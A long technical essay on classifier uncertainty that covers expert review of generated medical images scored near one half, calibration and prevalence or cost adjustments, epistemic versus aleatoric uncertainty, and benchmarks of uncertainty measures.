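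Correcting a model's probabilities may not improve the choice of cases for expert review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its cases. If a correction turns every 0.95 into 0.80 but keeps the cases in the same order, the least confident tenth still contains the same cases. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high.

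### A protocol for reviewing near-half images

The studies above suggest how to set up a review of generated images that a classifier scores near one half.

1. Generate images that score between 0.4 and 0.6, starting from many different patients. Check the score again on the exact file that the reviewers will see, because resizing or compression can change it.
2. Ask specialists who will not take part in the review to remove images with visible artefacts, and count how many they remove. They should keep images that are merely hard to diagnose.
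3. Add confident controls, meaning generated images that score below 0.05 or above 0.95 and have passed the same filter. Add real images that score between 0.4 and 0.6 as well. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) used hidden controls of this kind, with a real chest X-ray in 12 of the 96 sets its radiologists assessed.
4. Shuffle everything and hide the scores, the labels and the origin of each image. Reviewers should work alone.
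5. Have at least three reviewers judge every image. The two radiologists in the CompDiff study both assessed only 4 of the 92 different sets, which is too few to measure agreement.
6. Offer four answers: the two diagnoses, "cannot tell" and "not a real case". "Cannot tell" means that a real patient could look like this but the image does not settle the diagnosis. Without these options reviewers have to guess, and their guesses look like disagreement.
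7. Ask for reasons only after the diagnoses are complete. Show each near-half image between two versions pushed to either side, with left and right in random order. Ask what differs, in which direction, and whether it should affect the diagnosis.
8. Decide beforehand what result would count as a success, and choose the number of images accordingly.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses radiologists to check that editing software has removed a lesion. For each editing tool, it measures the share of images in which a majority of the radiologists still see the lesion, and it accepts the tool only if the upper end of the 95% interval for that share is at most 10%. With 36 images per tool, one such image is enough to reject the tool.

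A common measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who agree on 90% of images have a kappa of 0.8 if each of them uses both diagnoses equally often. If each calls 90% of the images harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. With three or more reviewers, one can average kappa over all pairs, as Žigutytė and colleagues do. A low value for near-half images is not a failure of the review if the same reviewers agree on the confident controls.

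### Reading the results

Suppose three dermatologists review 120 images from a melanoma classifier. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome for each image | Generated, 0.4 to 0.6 | Generated, confident | Real, 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two reviewers say "not a real case" | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| All three give the same diagnosis | 14 | 33 | 15 |
| Any other combination of answers | 18 | 5 | 24 |
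| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The reviewers rejected 8 of the generated images that the classifier scored near one half but only 2 of those it scored confidently, so the generator probably performs worse between the classes than within them. Those 8 images provide little information about real patients, and the analyst should set them aside.

The reviewers disagreed on 18 of the other 32 images, or 56%, compared with 13% of the accepted controls. The difference of 43 percentage points has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the near-half images are clearly harder to diagnose. If every disagreement were a two-to-one split and both diagnoses were equally common, the average kappa would be 0.25 for the near-half images and 0.82 for the controls.

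The reviewers failed to agree on 62% of the accepted real near-half images and 56% of the generated ones. These rates are close, so there is no sign that the generator caused the disagreement. With so few images, though, a true difference of 20 points could easily go undetected.

The 14 images with a unanimous diagnosis are the most useful for finding faults, because the classifier scored them near one half even though the specialists found them easy to diagnose. If the reviewers see pinker skin in the melanoma version of 9 of them, the developer can suspect that the classifier relies on skin colour and test this by shifting the colour of real photographs.

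The next step is to ask the reviewers what else they would need to know about the 18 difficult images. If they ask for a biopsy or the patient's history, the photograph lacks the necessary information, and no change to the classifier will supply it. If they need nothing more but still disagree about what counts as a melanoma, the category needs a clearer definition.

### Cost, artefacts and invented explanations

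Specialists' time is expensive. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so all 960 would take each of them about 24 hours. At the same pace, the diagnoses in the invented review above would take each person three hours. Reviewing only each cluster's prototypes, selected as Gomes and colleagues do, would shorten the list further but could miss rare faults.

Training the generator can take longer than the review. Each of DeGrave and colleagues' ten GANs took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, and a StylEx model took eight days on four of Google's specialised chips. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained their diffusion model without a classifier, so a hospital could in principle reuse it to examine several classifiers of the same kind of image. Generating each image took a little over a minute. Reusing the model avoids only some of the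 training, because they also had to train a second classifier to resist adversarial changes. When they used an ordinary classifier alone, the lesions that the diffusion model added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable.

Generators also introduce changes unrelated to the classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues' model seemed to smooth the retina when it removed lesions. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that irrelevant changes are a particular risk when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

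One remedy is to compare two generated images with each other, rather than one with its original, so that any distortion affecting both cancels out. DeGrave and colleagues did this. They also retrained some of their GANs and found that the same features still differed within the pairs. Including real images in the review also helps. Radiologists in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) found some generated mammograms unrealistic, but part of the problem may have been in the source images.

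Some artefacts remain hard to interpret. When Žigutytė and colleagues altered images of tumour tissue to look like healthy bowel lining, the membrane beneath the cells was occasionally incomplete. The generator may draw that membrane badly, or the classifier may label the tissue healthy even when the membrane is incomplete.

The hardest objection to answer is that experts can explain almost anything. In the StylEx study, medical experts saw a pale ring around the cornea grow thicker before they knew how the score had changed. They reasoned that both the ring and poor diabetes control become more common with age, so a thicker ring should raise the predicted probability of high blood sugar, but it lowered the probability. The panel then proposed that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older patients who were unusually healthy. Lang and colleagues checked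 this explanation against plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age. It may well be right, but the first explanation had sounded just as plausible.

They also report one result inconsistently. In the results section, they link a prediction of "abnormal" to overexposed chest X-rays, but in the abstract and discussion they link it to underexposed ones. They explain both versions by saying that hospitals X-ray sicker patients in bed.

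Reviewers should therefore state which way they expect the score to move before they see it, as the StylEx experts did with the corneal ring. The review could also include, as a control, pairs that differ visibly but have the same score. If reviewers find convincing reasons for those pairs too, their reasons for the others deserve less trust.

The strongest checks use real data. For a classifier that predicts race from chest X-rays, the panel expected high collarbones to raise the probability of "Black", because collarbones sit higher in bedside images and Black patients are in hospital more often, but the score moved the other way. A count of the dataset fits that result: the type of view used at the bedside made up 76% of White patients' images and 69% of Black patients'. Changing one feature in real images is a stronger check than counting, but DeGrave and colleagues could do it only for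 colour, because no existing tool could reliably alter most of the other features one at a time.

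## How calibration, class balance and costs move the one-half point

If specialists agree on how to label an image that a classifier scored at 0.5, the classifier may be relying on a poor feature, or its score may simply be on the wrong scale. Developers often adjust a classifier's outputs after training, which can move an image's score from 0.5 to 0.05. The common adjustments act on the logit, so we can calculate exactly which inputs they bring near one half.

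### Temperature scaling changes the width of the band

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The method divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature. They choose $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled data held back from training. With two classes the score becomes $\sigma(z/T)$. As in the film-review example, rescaling the logits leaves a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged.

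The band around one half does change. A score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when the logit is within $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ of zero. After scaling, $z/T$ has to meet that condition, so the raw logit must satisfy

$$|z| < 0.405\,T$$

At $T = 2$ the band is twice as wide in raw logits. The score of an input with a raw logit of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and every input with a raw score between 0.31 and 0.69 counts as near-half. A temperature below 1 narrows the band.

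The number of inputs that score near one half therefore depends on the temperature. If Teixeira and colleagues had halved their classifiers' logits before counting, they would have found at least as many near-half images in the same generated set, and probably many more.

With more than two classes, softening can also push a tie out of the band. In the six-logit example with a tie at 0.45, a temperature of 2 keeps the two classes tied but lowers both to 0.35, because the other four classes gain probability. This is another reason to search by the gap between the top two logits.

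### Platt scaling moves the boundary

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, which do not provide them, and fitted a sigmoid to their outputs after training. For a network, the adjusted score is

$$\sigma(az + b)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. If $b$ is not zero, the score is one half at $z = -b/a$ instead of at zero, and the boundary moves.

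Suppose the film-review classifier calls too many reviews positive, and the fit gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. The new boundary is at a raw logit of 2. The score of the review with two positive words and one negative drops from 0.525 to 0.28, while the score of the one with three positive words and one negative drops from 0.93 to 0.57. The second review is now the one near one half, so anyone who searched before the adjustment has to search again.

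These shifts are often worth making. On 104 two-class tabular datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that scaling with a bias term worked noticeably better than temperature scaling. In *CalArena*, Platt scaling of the logits was among the three best two-class methods on average.

### When the classes become rarer or more common

Medical classifiers are often trained on more balanced classes than they meet in use, according to Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Take a melanoma classifier trained on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless growths, and a clinic where 5% of the lesions are melanomas. Bayes' rule gives the odds that image $x$ shows a melanoma as

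$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{melanoma})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of melanomas, or prevalence. If only the prevalence changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the first factor stays the same. Taking logarithms then gives

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This correction is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and a $b$ that needs no fitting. If the positive class's share drops from 50% to 5%, every logit falls by 2.94. An image's score of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and the new one-half point lies where the uncorrected score is 0.95.

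| Adjustment | Raw score that becomes 0.5 | Raw scores that become 0.4 to 0.6 | A raw score of 0.88 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Platt scaling, $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$ | 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Prevalence from 50% to 5% | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.28 |

In expert review, dermatologists who judge generated lesions by what they see in their clinic may call every image with a raw score of 0.5 harmless. They would be right about 95% of the time if the images resembled real patients with that score. The dermatologists would agree with each other because of the prevalence they had in mind, not because the classifier's features were faulty. The organisers should tell reviewers which prevalence to assume and adjust the scores to match.

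Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a network on 500 examples of each class, then tested it on data where one class made up only 10% of cases. The correction raised accuracy to 94.0% from 90.1%, which was barely above the 90% that always choosing the common class would give.

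They also gave a procedure for cases where the new prevalence is unknown. It starts from the training prevalence, corrects the scores, takes their average as the new prevalence, and repeats. In the same test it estimated a prevalence of 14.7% when the true value was 10%, but accuracy still reached 93.6%. The procedure depends on good initial scores. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that with a miscalibrated model the estimate may not approach the true prevalence, however many cases there are.

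The formula also assumes that melanomas in the clinic look like melanomas in the training data. If the training images came from a hospital that sees advanced tumours, and the clinic finds small early ones, no constant shift will correct the scores. A developer who has labelled cases from the clinic can fit Platt scaling to them instead. The fitted $b$ already includes the change in prevalence, so applying the formula as well would count it twice.

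### When one error is worse than the other

Standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes, which is right only if both kinds of error cost the same. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and let $p$ be a calibrated probability of disease. Raising the alarm costs $(1-p)\,C_F$ on average, and staying silent costs $p\,C_M$. The two are equal at

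$$p^* = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. (If correct decisions have costs too, $C_F$ and $C_M$ are the extra costs of being wrong.)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, get the same 10% threshold from a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. They consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before doing a biopsy. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* nevertheless evaluates a prostate model at 20%, 25% and 30%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed about six more significant cancers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the patient, so there may be no single threshold to search around.

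The threshold can also differ between inputs. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 4%.

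In all these cases, a search at 0.5 looks in the wrong place, because the user's decision doesn't change there. With a threshold of 0.1, the doctor's decision changes at a logit of $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. To search there, the gradient search described earlier can minimise $(z + 2.20)^2$ instead of $z^2$. Around this threshold, a band with the same width in logits as 0.4 to 0.6 covers probabilities from 0.07 to 0.14.

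The score to search at has to account for both costs and prevalence. For the melanoma classifier trained at 50% prevalence and used at 5%, a true risk of 0.1, the threshold set by costs, corresponds to a raw logit of $-2.20 + 2.94 = 0.75$, or a raw score of 0.68. Adjusting for costs alone would place the search at a raw score of 0.1, where the true risk is 0.6%.

Experts may not find inputs near a cost-based threshold ambiguous. At a risk of 0.1, nine out of ten lesions are harmless, and three dermatologists might all call a lesion harmless but disagree about whether to biopsy it. A review of these images should therefore record what each doctor would do as well as their diagnosis.

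Developers sometimes build the costs into the training data instead. Elkan proves that keeping only one in nine negative examples makes a threshold of 0.5 correspond to the original 0.1, so a search near one half then targets the right decision boundary. Elkan still recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold afterwards, because rebalancing has little effect on what some standard methods learn.

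### How well calibrated classifiers are

A cost-based threshold is only useful if the probabilities are about right. In 2005, as Guo and colleagues recount, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks then in use were typically poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a small network designed in 1998.

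Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost every training image correctly. After that, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

Overconfidence has not grown steadily since then. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the leading image models of its time were better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

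| Network | Data | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| TreeLSTM | film reviews, two classes | 6.6% | 1.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

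Correcting an underconfident model requires a temperature below 1, which narrows the band of inputs scored near one half. Correcting the older, overconfident networks widens that band. A new model's uncorrected scores may therefore make too many inputs look uncertain.

Calibration results from photographs do not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images. Recalibration helped less on three of those sets than it had on photographs. In *CalArena*'s nearly 2,000 experiments, recalibration usually improved image classifiers, but no method consistently improved classical models on tabular data with two classes.

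*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are well calibrated after their initial training on text and that later training makes their calibration worse. According to *BaseCal* (2026), both training on example answers and training on human preferences can make them overconfident, which fits the overconfident moderation models described earlier.

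An overall calibration error reveals little about scores near one half because it weights each group of predictions by size. If 2% of inputs score between 0.4 and 0.6 and those scores are all wrong by 20 percentage points, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the total.

The usual version can also miss a misplaced boundary, because it uses only the confidence in the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 a score of 0.55 on a hundred inputs and 0.45 on another hundred, and the true shares of class 1 are 75% and 65%. Every score is 20 points too low. But the classifier predicts class 1 for the first group and the other class for the second, so it is right on 75 and 35 inputs, or 55% overall, which matches its confidence of 0.55. A developer who cares about the boundary should compare the score of one fixed class with how often that class occurs.

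### Why generated inputs need their own check

Even perfect calibration describes a population rather than single inputs. Flores and colleagues mention a forecast that gives every case the outcome's overall frequency as its score. When two classes are equally common, this forecast scores every case at 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated, even if a doctor would find every case obvious.

Real classifiers are less extreme, but the same averaging can hide errors. Suppose half of the real lesions with a score of 0.5 have a 90% chance of being melanomas and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50%, so the score is calibrated for the two groups combined. If a generator made only lesions like those in the first group, its images would still score 0.5, but about 90% of them would show melanomas.

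A generator is likely to distort the average in a similar way, because it chooses inputs by score and not by how often they occur. *JUCAL* describes networks that are underconfident where training data are dense and overconfident where they are sparse. A single temperature cannot correct both errors. They cancel in the validation set, but not if a search returns mostly unusual images.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on inputs unlike those used to fit the temperature. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images and applied them to damaged ones, such as blurred or noisy photographs. At the two most severe levels of damage, this raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points compared with leaving the scores alone. Generated images also come from outside the data used to fit the temperature, though they differ from damaged photographs.

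Nobody can biopsy a generated lesion or look up the intended value of a generated digit, so repeated human labels are the obvious substitute. If $n$ people label each image, the share $h$ who choose class 1 can be compared with the classifier's score $p$ for that class. Comparing only the averages of $h$ and $p$ is not enough, because a hundred clear ships and a hundred clear planes also give an average $h$ of one half. Averaging the squared difference $(h-p)^2$ over the images distinguishes ambiguous images from a mix of clear ones. For images scored 0.5 and labeled by ten people each, this average is about 0.025 if every person is equally likely to choose either class, and 0.25 if everyone agrees on every image.

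The 0.025 is sampling noise. Subtracting the average of $h(1-h)/(n-1)$ removes it, and the remainder estimates how far the scores are from the shares that a very large group would give. If the analyst also wants to compare kinds of image, it is best to choose the groups before seeing any answers. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) does this when looking for groups of cases where a model's average error is large.

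Keeping only the majority answer would spoil the check. If 60% of people see a duck and 40% a rabbit, the majority label is "duck", and a model fitted to such labels learns to give one answer a probability near 1. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human answers. Those fitted to the full spread were about 1.3 times as high for the CIFAR-10H photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for pairs of sentences where people judge whether one follows from the other. The largest gap between the top two logits that still counts as close would grow by the same factors.

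Part of the difference for sentences probably comes from how the sentence pairs were chosen rather than from the type of label. The pairs with a hundred human answers each were chosen for their ambiguity, while the single labels came from a separate validation set. A temperature that suits ordinary sentences would be too low for ambiguous ones even if both had the same kind of label. The result is therefore less informative about majority labels, but more relevant to near-half inputs, which are also selected hard cases.

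The share of people who choose each label measures what people think, and a whole panel can misread an image. Where these shares are an acceptable standard, a developer can fit $a$ and $b$ to them and repeat the search at the new boundary. The new search will find different images, so repeating the check requires new labels.

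## Why an output near one half does not measure ignorance

Even a classifier whose scores match people's answers can output 0.5 for two unrelated reasons. The input may not determine the label, or the classifier may have learned too little about inputs of that kind. *JUCAL* compares this to a patient seeing several doctors, who may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis or may each be sure of a different one.

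### Two causes of the same output

A single score does not distinguish these cases, but using several models together sometimes does. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities.

Suppose ten networks score the same input. If all ten output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and has an entropy of one bit. If five output 0 and five output 1, the average is again 0.5, with the same entropy. The usual way to separate the two, which Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sets out before criticising it, is to split the entropy of the average into two parts:

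$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

Here $p_m$ is the output of model $m$, $\bar p$ is the average output over all $M$ models, and $H$ is the entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, or how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which model is right.

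| Outputs of the ten models | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| five 0, five 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| five 0.3, five 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| nine 1, one 0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| all 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A search that uses only one of these networks would skip the input in the second row, because that network outputs either 0 or 1. In the fourth row, all the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the networks, although their average is far from one half. The last row could be a mistake that all ten networks share, which the formula would not reveal.

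### The same entropy in the middle of the data and far outside it

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, using a setting where they knew the true label frequencies. Three classes formed overlapping round clouds in a plane, with their centres at the corners of a triangle. Zargarbashi and colleagues fitted a small logistic regression to a few dozen labelled points, then moved a test point from the middle of the triangle through the centre of one cloud and far out the other side. They divided the entropy by its maximum to scale it from 0 to 1.

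They compared entropy with a measure based on what they call formability. They add the test point to the data with an assumed label, refit the model, and record how much the probability of that label rises. The probability rises little where many labelled points lie nearby, and a lot where none do.

The ten models show why this measures disagreement. When a label turns up at the test point, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability $p$ that the model gave to that label. The new average is $E[p^2]/E[p]$, so the rise is

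$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} - E[p] = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

If all ten models output 0.5, the variance is zero and learning the label leaves the average at 0.5. If five output 0 and five output 1, the label rules out the five that were wrong, and the average probability of that label rises from 0.5 to 1. Multiplying each label's rise by the label's probability and adding the results gives the total variance, shown in the last column below.

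| Position of the test point | True ambiguity (1 = three-way toss-up) | Entropy (1 = complete tie) | Formability variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the triangle | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Centre of one cloud | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Far beyond that cloud | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The entropy is close to its maximum in the first and last rows. The label is truly uncertain in the middle of the triangle, but far beyond the cloud it is practically certain, and the entropy is high there because the model has no data. On another path, which ran outward between two clouds, the same two classes stayed equally likely while the entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99, so the whole rise came from lack of data.

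The high entropy far from the data is partly due to the kind of model. Its input features fade to zero there, which leaves the classes nearly tied. Most neural networks tend to produce low-entropy outputs in such regions.

### Ignorance with a confident output

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always become highly confident far from their training data.

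The reason is that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Within each region of the input space, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains, an input $x$ multiplied by a growing number $t$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the difference between two logits is

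$$z_1(tx) - z_2(tx) = t\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights in that region and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the constants. The difference grows in proportion to $t$, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The film-review classifier is a single linear piece. A review with three positive words and one negative has a logit of 2.6 and scores 0.93. With ten times as many of each, the logit is 25.1 and the score is effectively 1. Multiplying the word counts by a growing $t$ pushes the score toward 0 or 1 unless the review has exactly twice as many positive words as negative ones, in which case the term that grows with $t$ is zero.

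*JUCAL* points out that confidence far from the data can be justified if one knows that the true logit is linear, and a review with thirty positive words and ten negative ones probably is positive. But the score is equally high when the extrapolation is wrong.

Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Very high confidence is still possible, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed with "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014).

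Nguyen and colleagues evolved images without starting from real ones. Their algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, randomly changed one of them, and used the result to replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. In one version, every pixel could change independently. In the other, a small network computed the image from the pixel coordinates, which produced regular patterns. For a digit classifier, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though nobody would recognise the images as digits.

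The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. Images evolved as independent pixels reached a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes still scored at least 99%. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88% in 5,000 generations. Adding a "fooling image" class and retraining did not protect the digit classifier, because even after many rounds of this, evolution found new images that fooled the retrained network. Some images also fooled a second network with different starting weights or a different design, so an ensemble of the two networks would have shown no disagreement on those images.

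These were the networks of 2014, but confident errors also occur on ordinary photographs in recent tests. *Softmax is not Enough* shows two CIFAR-100 images that a trained network scored 1.0 and 0.998. The first prediction was right. For the second image, the correct class ranked only 27th. The logits differed more than the probabilities did. A summary called the negative free energy,

$$-F(x) = \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

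was 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the hard one. Adding 5 to every logit also adds 5 to the negative free energy, a change that softmax cannot register.

The paper argues that this energy measures epistemic uncertainty because it follows from the density of inputs that the model implies. But that density is defined from the energy, so the argument does not show that it matches the real data. Ordinary training does not force it to match, since cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities. The better evidence is that, across the CIFAR-100 test set, the energy scores shifted steadily as the images became harder.

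A search for outputs near one half cannot find confident mistakes, because it discards every input the classifier scores confidently. Finding them requires a different target, such as a high probability for a wrong class, which Bayes-TrEx can also search for.

### Why softmax does better than the theory suggests

Softmax scores can help tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax ranks an unfamiliar image as less certain than a familiar one 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the data and network, where guessing would give 50%. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically add only one to five percentage points.

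Their explanation starts from the last layer. Leaving out the constant, the logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = \|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $h$ is the embedding, $w_i$ the weights for that class, and $\theta_i$ the angle between them. Training teaches a network to respond to features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those features, so its embedding tends to be short, and halving its length has the same effect on the probabilities as a temperature of 2. If the image does contain some of the features, they rarely occur in a familiar combination, so the embedding also tends to point away from every class.

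An embedding that points between the classes lowers the confidence reliably only if the class weights are spread evenly, like three arrows 120 degrees apart. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks come close to this arrangement. They also froze the last layer of a small digit classifier in various arrangements and trained the rest. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the networks with the even arrangement or the learned one were good at detecting pictures of clothes.

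In another test they reduced digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and ran a classifier on about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had digit-like features. This is consistent with the fooling images, because the sample contained only about one in 18 quadrillion of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns. Evolution can find meaningless patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence but that are far too rare to turn up in such a sample.

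To measure where softmax loses accuracy, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy ranked the images correctly 88.4% of the time on average. An estimate of the density of training data around an image's embedding reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer, which can be overconfident outside the data and gives low confidence to familiar but ambiguous images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose embeddings coincide with those of familiar ones. This division assumes that the density estimate is perfect, so errors in the estimate could account for some of the 7.4 points. Softmax entropy averaged 99.5% with a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to five other tasks.

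All this is good evidence that the theory about distant inputs is a poor guide to ordinary images. It is weaker evidence for searching near one half, because the percentages depend only on the order of the scores. If familiar images scored 0.9999 and unfamiliar ones 0.97, softmax would separate them perfectly, but no unfamiliar image would score near 0.5. Pearce and colleagues also limit their claim to training data with little ambiguity and to unfamiliar images from unrelated collections, and they exclude adversarial examples.

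### Grading uncertainty measures with ambiguous images

Testing whether a measure detects ambiguity requires images that are ambiguous regardless of the classifier's output. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, first looked for some in the MNIST test set. They checked the 300 images with the highest softmax entropy by hand and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not recognisable digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier failed to recognise.

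Their method, AmbiGuess, generates such images without using the classifier under test. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so no third class can interfere. The autoencoder represents each image as a code of two numbers, and training pushes the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them. Codes from the gap tend to produce images that combine features of both classes. A discriminator estimates how well a code fits each cluster, and the two estimates, rescaled to add up to one, form the image's label. For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept images whose two label probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so both lay between 0.375 and 0.625. To get varied images, they sampled more often where a small change in the code changes the image most.

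The labels come from the discriminator, not from people. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images per dataset and considered only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or unrecognisable. Most of the clothing images were overlays of two items, which would not occur in reality.

Generated images of this kind can be unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. Classifiers trained on ordinary digits ranked the two intended digits as the top two for only 32% of the images. When Weiss and colleagues added 20,000 similar images to the training data, that share rose to 95%. They used the retrained classifiers for the main test so the uncertainty would come mostly from ambiguity.

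The test compared 16 measures on four kinds of difficult input. Each cell gives the share of pairs in which the measure ranked the difficult image as more uncertain than an ordinary one, first for digits and then for clothes.

| Measure | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted, such as blurred | From the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
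| Entropy of an ensemble's average | 0.97, 0.89 | not tested | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.66 |
| Mutual information in the ensemble | 0.84, 0.57 | not tested | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Distance from training activations | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

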